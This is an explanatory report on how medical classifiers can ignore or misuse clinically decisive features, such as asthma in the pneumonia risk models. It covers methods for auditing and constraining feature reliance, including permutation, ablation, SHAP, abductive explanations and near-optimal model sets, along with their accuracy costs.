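# Making a medical classifier rely on clinically critical features without losing accuracy

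## Why an accurate classifier may ignore the features clinicians consider decisive

A medical classifier is a computer model that takes findings about a patient (age, symptoms, blood tests, perhaps an X-ray) and returns a diagnosis or the probability of an outcome such as death. Developers fit these models to the records of past patients. Many predict well, but a model can do so while ignoring the findings that clinicians treat as decisive, or while using them as evidence for the opposite outcome. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example, a group of pneumonia models from the mid-1990s.

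The project behind those models aimed to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate method produced readable if-then rules. According to one rule, a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The care was so effective that their risk of death fell below that of the general population. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble earlier and reach a doctor sooner.

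The records showed what happens to asthmatics who get fast, intensive treatment, but the hospitals needed to know what would happen without it. If they had sent asthmatics home because a model predicted they would survive, those patients would have lost the treatment that made their survival so likely.

The team judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead, which adds up a weight for each finding. Logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight and change it. The team knew several ways to correct that pattern in the networks too, but worried about what else the networks might have learned. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment. A network could then have learned that pregnancy is protective, and there would be no readable rule to reveal the mistake.

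The worry now looks sound. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the data with a generalised additive model (a sum of one curve per finding, plus a few terms for pairs of findings), and asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspect these two patterns have the same cause as the asthma one. A clinician can edit such a model by redrawing a single curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) illustrates this with an edit that gives asthmatics an average risk.

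According to Caruana, whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. An insurer that wants to know how many patients will die, given the care they actually get, should keep the pattern because it improves the forecast, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests looking at the data, because if developers added a missing variable that closely tracks asthma and retrained the model, asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk.

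*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) reports a similar puzzle from intensive care. Among patients who scored below 8 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully conscious), 28% of those without a breathing tube died, against 19% of those with one, even though needing a tube is not a sign of health. The tube may have saved lives, or doctors may have withheld it from patients they expected to die. Both explanations fit the death rates, so a model that learns from those rates cannot distinguish between them.

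### What training minimises

Developers split their records into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back to see how the model does on patients it has not met. Caruana and colleagues had 14,199 patients and used 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers to make a quantity called the loss, its average error over the training patients, as small as possible. Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*, write out the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, the cross-entropy:

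loss = −(1/N) × Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

N is the number of patients, y is 1 for a patient who had the outcome and 0 for one who did not, and p is the model's predicted probability of the outcome. Confident errors increase the sum heavily. With natural logarithms, a patient who died adds 0.11 if the predicted risk was 90%, and 2.30 if it was 10%.

The patient's findings affect the loss in that formula only through p, so two models that give every patient the same p have the same loss, even if one uses the oxygen level and the other uses pulse and breathing rate. Clinical findings tend to become abnormal together, so a model can often use one in place of another with almost no increase in loss.

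Accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, also hides errors on rare cases because it averages over all patients. If a decisive sign appears in 50 of 10,000 patients, a model that gets all 50 wrong loses half a percentage point of accuracy, which few developers would notice.

Accuracy is also misleading when the outcome is uncommon. In the pneumonia data 10.86% of the patients died, so a model that predicts survival for everyone is 89% accurate but useless. Medical papers therefore usually report the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the 1990s the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one pneumonia dataset, and were ahead by about 0.02 on the other. These gaps show roughly how much performance the team gave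 up for a model they could read. In the later study the additive model with pairs reached 0.857 on the second dataset, and logistic regression reached 0.843.

None of these figures would have revealed the asthma problem. The asthmatics in the test set had gone to intensive care too, so a model scored better by rating them as low-risk. Most of the measures in use would also miss the problem because they capture only average behaviour, as Oneto and Chicco (2025) note in *Nine quick tips for trustworthy machine learning in the biomedical sciences*. Guarantees for each patient, or for rare groups in critical condition, are still mostly unattainable.

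### Four things a clinician might be asking for

In this report, a critical feature is a symptom, measurement or image finding that clinicians believe a diagnosis or prognosis should depend on. A model's reliance on a feature is how much its predictions, or its accuracy, depend on that feature. The requirement that a model rely on critical features can mean at least four different things, and a model can meet one of them while failing another.

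At a minimum, a model that predicts death in intensive care should react when a patient's blood oxygen collapses. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested this by taking the records of five real patients who had survived with healthy vital signs, changing one vital sign at a time, and measuring the predicted risk. One of their neural networks, which processes each vital sign separately before combining them, barely reacted to abnormal oxygen or glucose. For dangerously rapid breathing, it predicted an average risk of 0.05, below the 0.22 threshold for high risk. Across all the tests in which a single vital sign was critical, this network recognised 22.4% of cases. The other two models, a simpler neural network and a logistic regression, each recognised just under 38%.

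These cases are artificial. Real patients whose oxygen stays critically low for two days rarely have perfect readings everywhere else, so a model could do badly on this test and still catch most real patients with low oxygen because their other signs worsen too. But the test does show that the network would be little help with a patient whose only warning sign is low oxygen.

A model can use a critical feature but get the direction of its effect wrong. The pneumonia models did use asthma, so a ranking of features by importance might well have looked reassuring. Pias and colleagues found a similar error with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up scores for eye opening, movement and speech. The simpler of their two neural networks predicted a lower risk of death for a patient with the worst possible eye and movement scores than for a patient one point better on each, with speech normal in both.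 A patient who speaks normally but neither opens their eyes nor moves would be unusual, so that comparison alone is weak evidence, but the predicted risk also fell more generally at the bottom of the scale. Logistic regression got the direction right.

A clinician may go further and want the model to use only these features. A classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays should rely on the lungs and ignore a corner marker that identifies the hospital, since such shortcuts tend to fail at other hospitals. In tabular records, deleting the unwanted input often does not enforce this. Caruana lists deletion as something that cannot solve the asthma problem. Even without the asthma field, a model can partly reconstruct who has asthma from the wheezing and chronic lung disease also recorded in the pneumonia data. If applied too broadly, the restriction can also exclude sound information, such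 as the patient's age.

The strongest requirement is that the feature alone should determine the diagnosis. In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) call a feature, or a combination of features, a critical property if clinicians would give every patient who has it a positive diagnosis without further information. This is much narrower than the sense given above. They also want the model to base its diagnosis of such patients solely on the critical property, but their formal condition is weaker. It requires every minimal set of findings that guarantees the model's diagnosis to contain the critical property, so a set made up of that property and the patient's age would pass. In a relaxed version, only one such minimal set has to contain it. For most clinical purposes, the relaxed version seems closer to what anyone wants, since it does no harm if other findings also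 support a correct diagnosis.

Few clinical findings are decisive enough to settle every case. Sirocchi and colleagues use two rules from public health guidelines on diabetes. Under one, a body mass index of at least 30 and a blood glucose of at least 126 imply diabetes. Under the other, an index of at most 25 and a glucose of at most 100 imply good health. Their data are the records of 768 women of the Pima people in the United States. In training, the rule for good health had no exceptions, but the rule for diabetes did, so a model that always followed the diabetes rule would lose accuracy by misclassifying some of the women.

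### Hard and soft constraints

Developers can impose any of these requests in two ways. A hard constraint is a rule that the trained model cannot break, for example that predicted risk never falls as a certain measurement rises. A soft constraint, or penalty, is a term added to the training loss that makes the unwanted behaviour expensive but still possible. Training then minimises

loss + λ × penalty

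where λ (lambda), the penalty strength, sets how much the penalty weighs against prediction error. At λ = 0 the constraint is absent. As λ grows, the model gives up more and more accuracy on the training patients to avoid the penalty, and for very large values the soft constraint behaves much like a hard one.

Sirocchi and colleagues tried a method near each end of this range. For the hard version, they built a decision tree (a model that sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions) whose first questions were the two guideline rules. Women who met the rule for good health were classified as healthy without further questions. Women who met the rule for diabetes went on to further questions, so the tree had to check that rule, but the rule alone did not determine the answer. For the soft version, they trained a neural network with a loss that counted errors four times as much for patients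 about whom the guideline was right. This reweighting is not a separate penalty term, but it similarly discourages the network from contradicting the guideline without preventing it from doing so.

### What a constraint does to accuracy

A constraint cannot lower the best achievable training loss, because it only removes models from consideration. It improves predictions on new patients if it stops the model from fitting coincidences in the training data, but worsens them if it rules out real patterns.

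(The statement is about the best achievable loss. Training algorithms often stop short of the best, so in a particular run the constrained model may happen to come out ahead even on the training set.)

The accuracy lost to a constraint is the unconstrained model's performance minus the constrained model's on the same patients. In the diabetes study, the reweighted network had an accuracy of 0.754 against 0.764 for the ordinary one, a loss of 0.010 that was not statistically significant. The share of diabetics it identified rose from 0.597 to 0.721, while precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.690 to 0.632. Lowering the ordinary network's threshold for predicting diabetes would produce much the same pattern. The AUC should distinguish a better model from a lower threshold, since it does not depend on the threshold. But the AUC that Sirocchi and colleagues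 report for both networks equals the balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on sick and healthy patients) to three decimals, as it would if computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities. The guideline may therefore have improved the network's ability to tell diabetics from healthy patients, or it may only have made the network predict diabetes more often.

With the rules built in, the decision tree's accuracy fell from 0.713 to 0.695 and the share of diabetics it caught was almost unchanged, again with no significant difference. Neither constraint clearly hurt performance, and only the soft one had much effect.

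Forcing a pneumonia model to treat asthma as a risk factor must raise the lowest achievable training loss if asthma's apparent protective effect helps prediction at all. It would probably also lower the AUC on the test set, because the test patients with asthma received the same intensive care. Caruana and colleagues do not report the AUC of a repaired model, so the size of the drop is unknown. Any lost accuracy would have been no use for deciding whom to admit, because it came from predicting how patients do with intensive care that they would not get if the model's predictions were followed.

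### The order of work

The first step in correcting a model is to name the critical features and specify which of the four requests applies to each. This takes clinical judgement, and it matters because a penalty that makes a model use a feature does not ensure that the model uses it in the right direction. The second step is to audit the unconstrained model, which may already behave acceptably. It makes sense to constrain the training only after this audit, and then to measure how much accuracy is lost on patients whom neither model has seen.

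The last step is an external test on patients from a hospital or period that supplied no training data. This is the best available check on whether the lost accuracy was real, because a pattern peculiar to one hospital will usually fail at another. An external test might still have missed the asthma rule. If every hospital sends its asthmatics straight to intensive care, asthma looks protective in every hospital's records, and recognizing the problem requires knowing how doctors treat asthma.

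## Naming the critical features and testing whether a model uses them

Developers usually take their list of critical features from clinical guidelines and scores, the medical literature, a survey of clinicians, or the patient records.

### Where the list comes from

Guidelines and scores are convenient because they are public and give exact thresholds. Researchers have used the contents of SAPS-I, a severity score for intensive care, and of R-ISS, a staging system for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. But a guideline may serve a different purpose from the model. Sonna and Grastien point out that major guidelines use critical symptoms to define escalation pathways and to list conditions that doctors must not miss. A symptom that requires an urgent test does not establish the diagnosis, and most patients who have it may turn out to be healthy. Developers who turn such a symptom into a diagnostic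 rule will force the model to raise false alarms. Even a threshold meant for diagnosis can have exceptions, as the diabetes rule did in the data that Sirocchi and colleagues used.

The literature covers many findings that no guideline mentions, and it often gives the direction of an effect. That direction may not hold in the model, because a published effect usually holds only after adjustment for particular other variables. A model with different inputs can correctly learn a weaker or even opposite effect.

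Surveying clinicians is useful when nothing suitable has been published, as researchers did for prostate cancer. Surveys can also reveal exceptions and facts about local practice, such as where the hospital sends its asthmatics. But clinicians disagree, and their answers depend on how the question is framed. The same doctor can answer "Does this finding worry you?" differently from "Does this finding raise the risk in a patient who is otherwise the same?"

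The remaining option is to search the records for combinations of findings that always accompany the disease. This needs no clinicians and may find something they overlooked, but it also picks up coincidences. A combination that is right for 95% of patients has about a 15% chance of showing no exceptions among 37 patients with that combination, and a search tries many combinations. With 13 yes-or-no features, there are 2,288 possible combinations of three values.

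Rule mining also picks up the effects of treatment. Mining the pneumonia records, for example, could easily have returned asthma as a sign of survival. Mined rules are also a poor independent check on the model because they come from the same data. An ordinary model is likely to learn a pattern with no exceptions in its training data without help. Sonna and Grastien accept mined rules only as candidates that need careful validation.

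### Shuffling a feature

A small model is enough to compare four tests of reliance. It works like a bedside score. Finding A is worth 2 points, and findings B and C are worth 1 point each. The model diagnoses illness at 2 points or more, which means either A is present or B and C both are. Suppose that each finding occurs in half of all patients, independently of the others, and that the model is always right.

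Permutation importance is the simplest test. The tester measures the model's accuracy, shuffles one feature's values among the patients, and measures the accuracy again. The drop in accuracy is the feature's importance. Because the shuffle is random, testers repeat it several times and average the drops. In the small model, shuffling A lowers accuracy by 37.5 percentage points, and shuffling B or C lowers it by 12.5.

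Shuffling can understate a feature's importance when features overlap. Suppose a finding D is present exactly when A is, and the model gives A and D one point each instead of giving A two. Its diagnoses stay the same, but shuffling A now lowers accuracy by only 18.75 percentage points, because D still contributes one of the two points. With more duplicates, the measured importance of each could shrink to almost nothing.

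This happens with real data. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, from the software library scikit-learn, trains a random forest (many decision trees that vote) on measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast tumours. The model was about 97% accurate on test patients. Yet shuffling any single feature reduced accuracy on the training patients by at most 0.012, or about five patients, which taken at face value would suggest that none of the 30 features mattered.

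Overlap can also push the scores up. Radius and perimeter describe the same nucleus, so shuffling the radius produces impossible nuclei, with a tiny radius and a huge perimeter, that the model never saw in training. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) demonstrates the effect with two simulated features that rise and fall together. The real points lie along a diagonal, but the shuffled points fill the whole square, including regions where a random forest has almost no training data. The forest's errors there count towards the feature's importance, so correlated features look more important than they are. Neural networks have the same weakness.

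Shuffling a feature's values only among similar patients is an obvious fix, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that it changes what the importance score means and, in the worst case, breaks the method. The score now measures what the feature adds once the others are known, so a critical finding with a close duplicate scores near zero even if the model uses nothing else. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes several milder restrictions that keep the shuffled patients closer to real ones, and reports that they identify the variables that generated the data much better. This is only partly reassuring for an audit, because a given model doesn't necessarily use those variables, and the auditor wants to catch models that ignore a real cause of the disease.

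Permutation has two other weaknesses, both unrelated to overlap. It gives a rare sign a low score even when the model relies on it heavily. If 50 of 10,000 patients have the sign, shuffling changes the value for at most 100 patients, so accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point. The drop in accuracy also does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's prediction, so permutation would not have exposed the asthma pattern.

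### Removing a feature and retraining

In an ablation test, the developer trains a new model without the feature and compares it with the original on the same test patients. This avoids creating impossible patients, since the new model is given only real patients' data. For this reason, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* argues for fitting at least one more model.

But the result describes the data more than it describes the original model. In the earlier version, where A is worth two points and the model never uses D, shuffling A lowers accuracy by 37.5 points. Deleting A and retraining doesn't lower accuracy at all, because the new model uses D instead. Ablation therefore gives A a score of zero, even though the original model relied on it completely.

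The scikit-learn developers saw the same thing on the breast data. They grouped the 30 measurements by how closely they rise and fall together, kept one from each group and trained a new forest, which was again 97% accurate. So most of the measurements were replaceable, but this does not show which of them the first forest had been using. (The test set holds 143 patients, so one patient is worth 0.7 of a percentage point and a small loss could easily go unnoticed.)

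Ablation with retraining is therefore a weak test of whether an existing model uses a feature, but a fairly good predictor of how new training runs will turn out. If deleting a shortcut and retraining doesn't lower accuracy, a constraint that forbids the shortcut should lower it little, as long as the model cannot rebuild the shortcut from the remaining inputs. When accuracy also holds without a critical feature, ordinary training does little to favor that feature over its substitutes.

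### SHAP attributions

Permutation and ablation both produce averages over many patients, whereas SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) scores each feature for a single prediction. It starts from the model's average prediction, adds the patient's feature values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order, or approximates that average when there are too many.

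In the small model 62.5% of patients are ill, so the average prediction is 0.625. For a patient with all three findings the prediction is 1, and the difference of 0.375 is divided among the findings. If A comes first, it receives the whole 0.375. If B comes first, the prediction rises to 0.75, and A receives the remaining 0.25 if it comes second. If A comes last, it receives nothing, because B and C have already raised the prediction to 1. Averaged over the six orders, A receives 0.208, and B and C receive 0.083 each.

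SHAP scores have a sign, so they are better than permutation at catching features that move the prediction in the wrong direction. In a pneumonia model that had learned the asthma pattern, asthma should get a negative score in a patient who has it. The scores also correctly rank A above B and C, but they don't show that A alone guarantees the diagnosis.

A score also depends on the comparison group. If 90% of patients in that group had finding A instead of 50%, its score for the same patient would fall from 0.208 to 0.042, even though the model is the same. A critical sign can therefore look minor when most patients on a ward have it.

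SHAP also has to fill in the values it has not yet revealed. If it draws them from random patients, it creates impossible combinations, and the model has to extrapolate as it does under permutation. If it draws them from similar patients, D gets credit because it helps predict A, even though the model never uses D. Neither choice is right for every purpose, and an auditor should at least know which one the software uses. A developer can also manipulate attributions by training a model to produce reassuring ones while its diagnoses stay much the same.

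### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation is a set of a patient's feature values that guarantees the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. Dropping any value from the set would lose the guarantee, though a different set with fewer values may also work.

To find one, software starts with all the patient's values and tries removing them one by one. After each removal, it searches for any possible patient who shares the remaining values but gets a different prediction. If one exists, the software puts the removed value back. Otherwise it leaves the value out.

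The search is easy for a points score, because we only need to check the case where every free feature takes the value that lowers the total most. In the small model, if A is fixed and B and C are absent, the total is still 2, so A guarantees the diagnosis. If only B is fixed, the total can be as low as 1, so B does not guarantee it. Logistic regression on yes-or-no features works the same way, with weights in place of points. In a neural network the features interact, so the search needs a specialised solver and can take far longer.

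A patient with all three findings has two abductive explanations, {A} and {B, C}. The order of removal determines which one the procedure finds. If it tries to drop A first, it succeeds because B and C are enough, and it then has to keep both. If it tries to drop B first, it ends with {A}.

Unlike SHAP, this method gives an exact guarantee. But the guarantee covers every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. An explanation may include the perimeter of a nucleus only to rule out impossible nuclei with a large radius and a small perimeter. Researchers can reduce this problem by restricting the search to combinations that obey known rules about the data. The method also doesn't measure the strength of a finding, so one worth 2 points and one worth 20 look the same if each is enough on its own.

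### The audit by Sonna and Grastien

Sonna and Grastien use abductive explanations to compare a model's reasoning with a clinician's. A critical property is one that is enough by itself for clinicians to settle the diagnosis, and a patient who has it is a critical case. An explanation is critical if it contains the whole property, and aligned if it also yields a positive diagnosis. Under the strict criterion, a model is aligned only if every explanation for every critical case is aligned.

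Their audit goes through the critical cases one at a time:

1. If the model's diagnosis is negative, the case counts as misclassified.
2. If it is positive, the software removes the features in the critical property and checks whether the patient's other values still guarantee the diagnosis.
3. If they do, the case counts as misaligned. If they do not, it counts as aligned.

For the patient with findings A, B and C, let A be the critical property. The model fails the test because B and C are also a good reason for the diagnosis and still guarantee it when A is removed. Yet the model diagnoses illness in every patient who has A, which is about all a clinician could want from it. It meets the relaxed criterion, because the single explanation {A} is enough. Sonna and Grastien propose this version in their discussion but leave its validation to future work.

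Neither criterion directly tests what makes a property critical. A model might diagnose illness only when A and some unrelated finding E are both present. A patient with both has a single explanation, {A, E}, which contains A, so the model passes even the strict criterion for that patient. The model will miss anyone who has A without E, but the audit will reveal this only if the dataset includes such a patient. A simpler check would be to fix the critical property, let everything else vary, and search for any patient with a negative diagnosis. The software for abductive explanations can already do this.

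The procedure is also more lenient than the definition when a property has several parts. The definition requires every explanation to contain all the parts, but Step 2 removes them all together, so a model passes if it needs at least one of them. The published shares of aligned cases are therefore upper limits on what the definition would give.

Sonna and Grastien applied the audit to the breast tumour data and to records of 303 heart patients from the Cleveland Clinic. They also used a survey of 1,242 technology workers, where the outcome was whether someone had sought mental health treatment. On these data, they compared a single-layer neural network, logistic regression, and a classifier they call SGD after its training method, stochastic gradient descent. They first converted every feature to yes or no, splitting at the median for the breast data and at clinical thresholds for the heart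 data.

No clinician supplied the critical properties. Sonna and Grastien mined them by looking for combinations that no negative case had:

| Data | Mined critical property | Cases with it | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | few concave points in the outline of the nuclei (mean below 0.033) and low texture (mean below 18.84) | 180 | about 14% for SGD, lower for the others |
| Heart disease | woman, typical angina, no major vessels coloured on fluoroscopy (a moving X-ray) | 37 | over 94% for SGD, about 86% for the neural network |
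| Mental health | a combination of five survey answers | 16 | not audited, too few cases |

Logistic regression ranked between the other two models on both audited datasets. None of the models misclassified a critical case, but this was a fairly easy test because the properties held without exception in their training data. The best and worst heart models differed by about three patients out of 37, too few to recommend one model over another.

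The low figure for breast tumours probably reflects the measurements more than the models. Each patient has eight features, and several describe the size or shape of the same nuclei, so when two are removed, the other six will often be enough for the diagnosis. Sonna and Grastien suggest instead that clinical thresholds may have helped the heart models, but they did not test this, and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

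They also counted which feature values mattered most for positive diagnoses. For the heart data, the top value for both logistic regression and SGD was the absence of coloured vessels, which is part of the mined property. For the breast data, none of the top values were part of the mined property. They take this as a sign that a simple relevance ranking can help detect misalignment, though two datasets are weak evidence. The breast counts are also hard to interpret. The neural network's counts total 162 across all features, yet each of the 357 positive diagnoses must have an explanation containing at least one feature. Perhaps the counts cover distinct patient profiles, since many patients become identical once their measurements are reduced to yes or no.

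In the mental health data, the top value was being a US citizen for two of the models and having medical coverage for the neural network. Neither is a symptom, but both make sense as predictors because the outcome is seeking treatment, which depends on access to care as well as on illness.

According to the abstract, the Sonna and Grastien approach "preserves predictive accuracy". This is because the experiments audit existing models, which doesn't change their predictions. Sonna and Grastien train no model under a constraint, so their results provide no evidence about how forcing a model to rely on critical features would affect its accuracy.

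### Signs of health in place of symptoms

The larger problem is that the "positive" patients in the breast data are almost certainly those without cancer. Sonna and Grastien count 357 positive cases, but the standard file contains 357 benign tumours, coded as 1, and only 212 malignant ones, according to the documentation for scikit-learn's *load_breast_cancer*.

The mined property fits this reading. Cancer tends to make nuclei larger and more irregular, so few concave points and low texture suggest a benign tumour. Sonna and Grastien conclude that no patient without breast cancer has both features. With the labels corrected, no patient with breast cancer has both, while about half of the benign tumours do.

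The heart data seem to have the same fault, though the evidence is less direct. *Heart Disease Databases*, the original documentation by Aha (1988), lists 164 Cleveland patients without heart disease and 139 with it. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) page uses 0 to mean that no major vessel has narrowed by more than half. Sonna and Grastien have 165 positive cases, which is one more than the number of healthy patients and 26 more than the number of sick ones.

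A likely explanation is that Sonna and Grastien used an altered copy of the heart data, though they do not say which copy they used. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (2026) compares popular copies with the original files and identifies a 303-row version on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, in which the outcome is reversed. *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks* appears to use an altered copy, since it also reports 165 positive and 138 negative patients, in a file it describes as a cleaned derivative of the Cleveland data.

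If the heart labels are reversed, the absence of coloured vessels makes sense as part of the mined property, because heart patients in these data tend to have more of them. Typical angina does not fit, since it is the classic symptom of narrowed coronary arteries. But *Typical Angina, Reversed* reports that the original documentation swaps the codes for typical angina and for no symptoms, and that many copies repeat the mistake, so the women in the mined group may not have had typical angina.

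Some copies also repeat patients. One popular Kaggle version has 1,025 rows but only 302 different Cleveland patients, so a rule mined from it would seem to have more than three times its real support.

The abductive explanations are still valid, because they depend on what the model computes, not on what its outputs are called. But if the labels are reversed, the audit measured whether the models relied on certain signs of health when they classified patients as healthy, not whether they relied on critical symptoms. PulseAugur, a news site with machine-written summaries, reports that Sonna has since withdrawn the preprint, but gives no reason. The paper had already appeared in the proceedings of a conference in February 2026.

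A reversed rule makes an audit table misleading, but it would do more harm in training. If a developer imposed the breast rule as written as a hard constraint on a model trained with correct labels, the model would have to diagnose cancer in all 180 patients with the reassuring combination. Its accuracy could not exceed 68%, and the loss would come from the reversed rule, not from giving up a shortcut.

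A pathologist would probably have rejected this rule within seconds, but only if it was written in words. "Few concave points and low texture mean cancer" is plainly backwards, but a clinician would be unlikely to spot the error in the paper's notation, x₂ = 0 ∧ x₈ = 0. Reviewers should also see how many patients a rule covers and which outcome the file codes as 1. Developers can do part of the check without a clinician by comparing the number of positive cases in the file with the original documentation before they mine any rules.

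## When a model can rely on different features at no cost in accuracy

An audit describes a single trained model. If the developer trains again on the same records, the new model may be just as accurate but rely on different features, because neural network training starts from random internal numbers that can differ between runs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out test patients. The developer can't use the test score to choose between these models, so which one the hospital gets is largely a matter of chance.

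### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues' most detailed medical example is a network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions of the network, using five random starts for each of three designs. On ordinary test patients, the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that combines precision with the share of injuries caught.

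They then altered the test records. In one version, they moved all of a patient's measurements to a different time of day. In a harsher version, they also deleted the blood tests not directly related to kidney injury. Hospitals usually measure creatinine, the blood marker that defines the injury, in a routine morning round, and take extra samples from patients who need closer watching. The timing of a test therefore reflects hospital routine and doctors' concern more than the state of the kidneys, although kidney function varies somewhat over the day.

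The changes lowered the scores and spread them further apart. Of two networks that differed only in their random start, one changed its predicted risks far more than the other. Both also reversed some of their yes-or-no warnings, but mostly not the same ones. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day predicted just as well on the unaltered records, so the original networks had been using the clock without needing it. (The new network might still infer the time from which tests appear together.)

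The evidence from images is more mixed. Ten networks for diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their last training stage. Their AUC varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the ordinary test set. Only 287 test images came from that type of camera, but the difference was larger than such a small sample would explain (p = 0.007). In a similar experiment on skin conditions, accuracy on some skin types varied noticeably between networks. The variation was larger than chance would easily produce for only one skin type (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence because four types were tested.

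Underspecification differs from the problem with the pneumonia records, where using the asthma pattern improved the test score. Using ink marks on skin photographs can improve the score in the same way. Doctors draw these marks around lesions they suspect are cancerous, sometimes because of information the photograph does not contain. A network that ignores the ink therefore cannot match the score of one that uses it, unless both are tested on unmarked skin.

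Any constraint that removes a shortcut lowers the test score if using the shortcut improves accuracy on the data. If the training procedure is instead underspecified, the constraint only has to select one of the good models that training could have returned anyway, and D'Amour and colleagues expect no loss of accuracy.

Developers can look for underspecification by training several times from different random starts and auditing each model. If reliance on a critical feature varies while the score stays the same, the data do not determine how much a model must rely on that feature. Consistent reliance across runs does not rule out underspecification, because the network's design may bias every run in the same way, and different random starts produce only a small share of the possible models. Each retrained model also needs its own audit, because one model's passing result is weak evidence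 about the next.

### The near-optimal set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, replace the question of how much one model relies on a feature with the question of how much any good model could. They first define a near-optimal set, also known as a Rashomon set after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently:

R(ε) = { f in F : average loss of f ≤ average loss of f_ref + ε }

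F is a class of models, such as all logistic regressions on a given list of findings. The reference model f_ref is the benchmark, such as the best model so far or a flowchart that an emergency department already uses. The margin ε is the extra loss that the developer will accept. The averages are over the whole patient population, so developers have to estimate them from a sample.

For each model in the set, reliance on a feature is a ratio:

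reliance = loss with the feature shuffled / ordinary loss

This is permutation importance expressed as a ratio instead of a difference. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means shuffling the feature doubles the loss. The value can fall below 1 if the model has the feature's direction wrong relative to the data, because shuffling then removes a source of error. The asthma pattern would not produce such a value, since it agreed with the data.

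Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the near-optimal set:

[ minimum of reliance over R(ε), maximum of reliance over R(ε) ]

If the maximum reliance is high, at least one good model relies heavily on the feature, so a developer can get strong reliance while adding at most ε to the loss. If the minimum is high, every good model already relies heavily on the feature, and a constraint to make the model use it would be pointless, though the model might still need a constraint on the direction of the feature's effect. A constraint is most worthwhile when the minimum is low and the maximum is high, because ordinary training could produce a model that relies heavily on the feature or one that relies on it very little.

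Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers can discard a feature with little loss of accuracy if even the maximum reliance on it is low. That advice is risky for a rare but critical feature, because its maximum will be low even if the feature settles the diagnosis when present.

The range depends only on the class of models, the margin and the patients, not on the training algorithm. It is therefore a better guide to how much accuracy a constraint would lose than the reliance of whichever model the developer happened to train.

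### A worked example with two features

A small regression shows how the range depends on the overlap between features. Let x₁ be the critical feature and x₂ another finding. Both are standardised, meaning that they have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. The outcome is

y = x₁ + 0.5 x₂ + noise

where the noise has variance 1 and is unrelated to either feature. With plenty of data, least squares finds the weights 1 and 0.5, and the remaining squared error is 1, which is all noise.

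Now suppose that the developer forbids x₂. This is the simplest version of restricting a model to the features that experts chose, which researchers have also tried on real records. To find the cost, split x₂ into the part that x₁ predicts and a remainder u, which has variance 1 and no correlation with x₁:

x₂ = r x₁ + √(1 − r²) u

Substituting this into the outcome gives

y = (1 + 0.5r) x₁ + 0.5 √(1 − r²) u + noise

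A model that uses only x₁ can match the first term exactly by raising the weight on x₁ to 1 + 0.5r. It cannot predict the second term, so its squared error rises by that term's variance, 0.25(1 − r²). The increase is 0.25, a quarter of the original error, if the features are uncorrelated, and about 0.024 if r = 0.95.

By the same argument, dropping the critical feature and keeping x₂ adds 1 − r². At r = 0.95 this is only 0.098.

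Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for linear models that gives the reliance of any pair of weights. The table uses a margin of 0.1, or 10% of the lowest possible error.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Added error without x₂ | 0.25 | 0.024 |
| Added error without x₁ | 1.00 | 0.098 |
| Reliance of the best model on x₁ | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lowest reliance on x₁ within the margin | 2.2 | 1.0 |
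| Highest reliance on x₁ within the margin | 3.4 | 8.1 |

The best model relies on x₁ equally in both columns, so an audit of that model alone would miss the difference. Every good model needs x₁ when the features are uncorrelated, but when they are strongly correlated, a good model can ignore x₁ entirely or rely on it far more than the best model does. Constraining a model's reliance on features therefore reduces accuracy less when the features are redundant than when they carry independent information.

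However, a developer who pushes reliance as high as the margin allows may damage the rest of the model. The model with a reliance of 8.1 has weights of 2 and −0.5, so it treats x₂ as protective although x₂ raises the outcome. The model that drops x₂ has a reliance of 5.2, loses less accuracy, and gets the direction of x₁ right.

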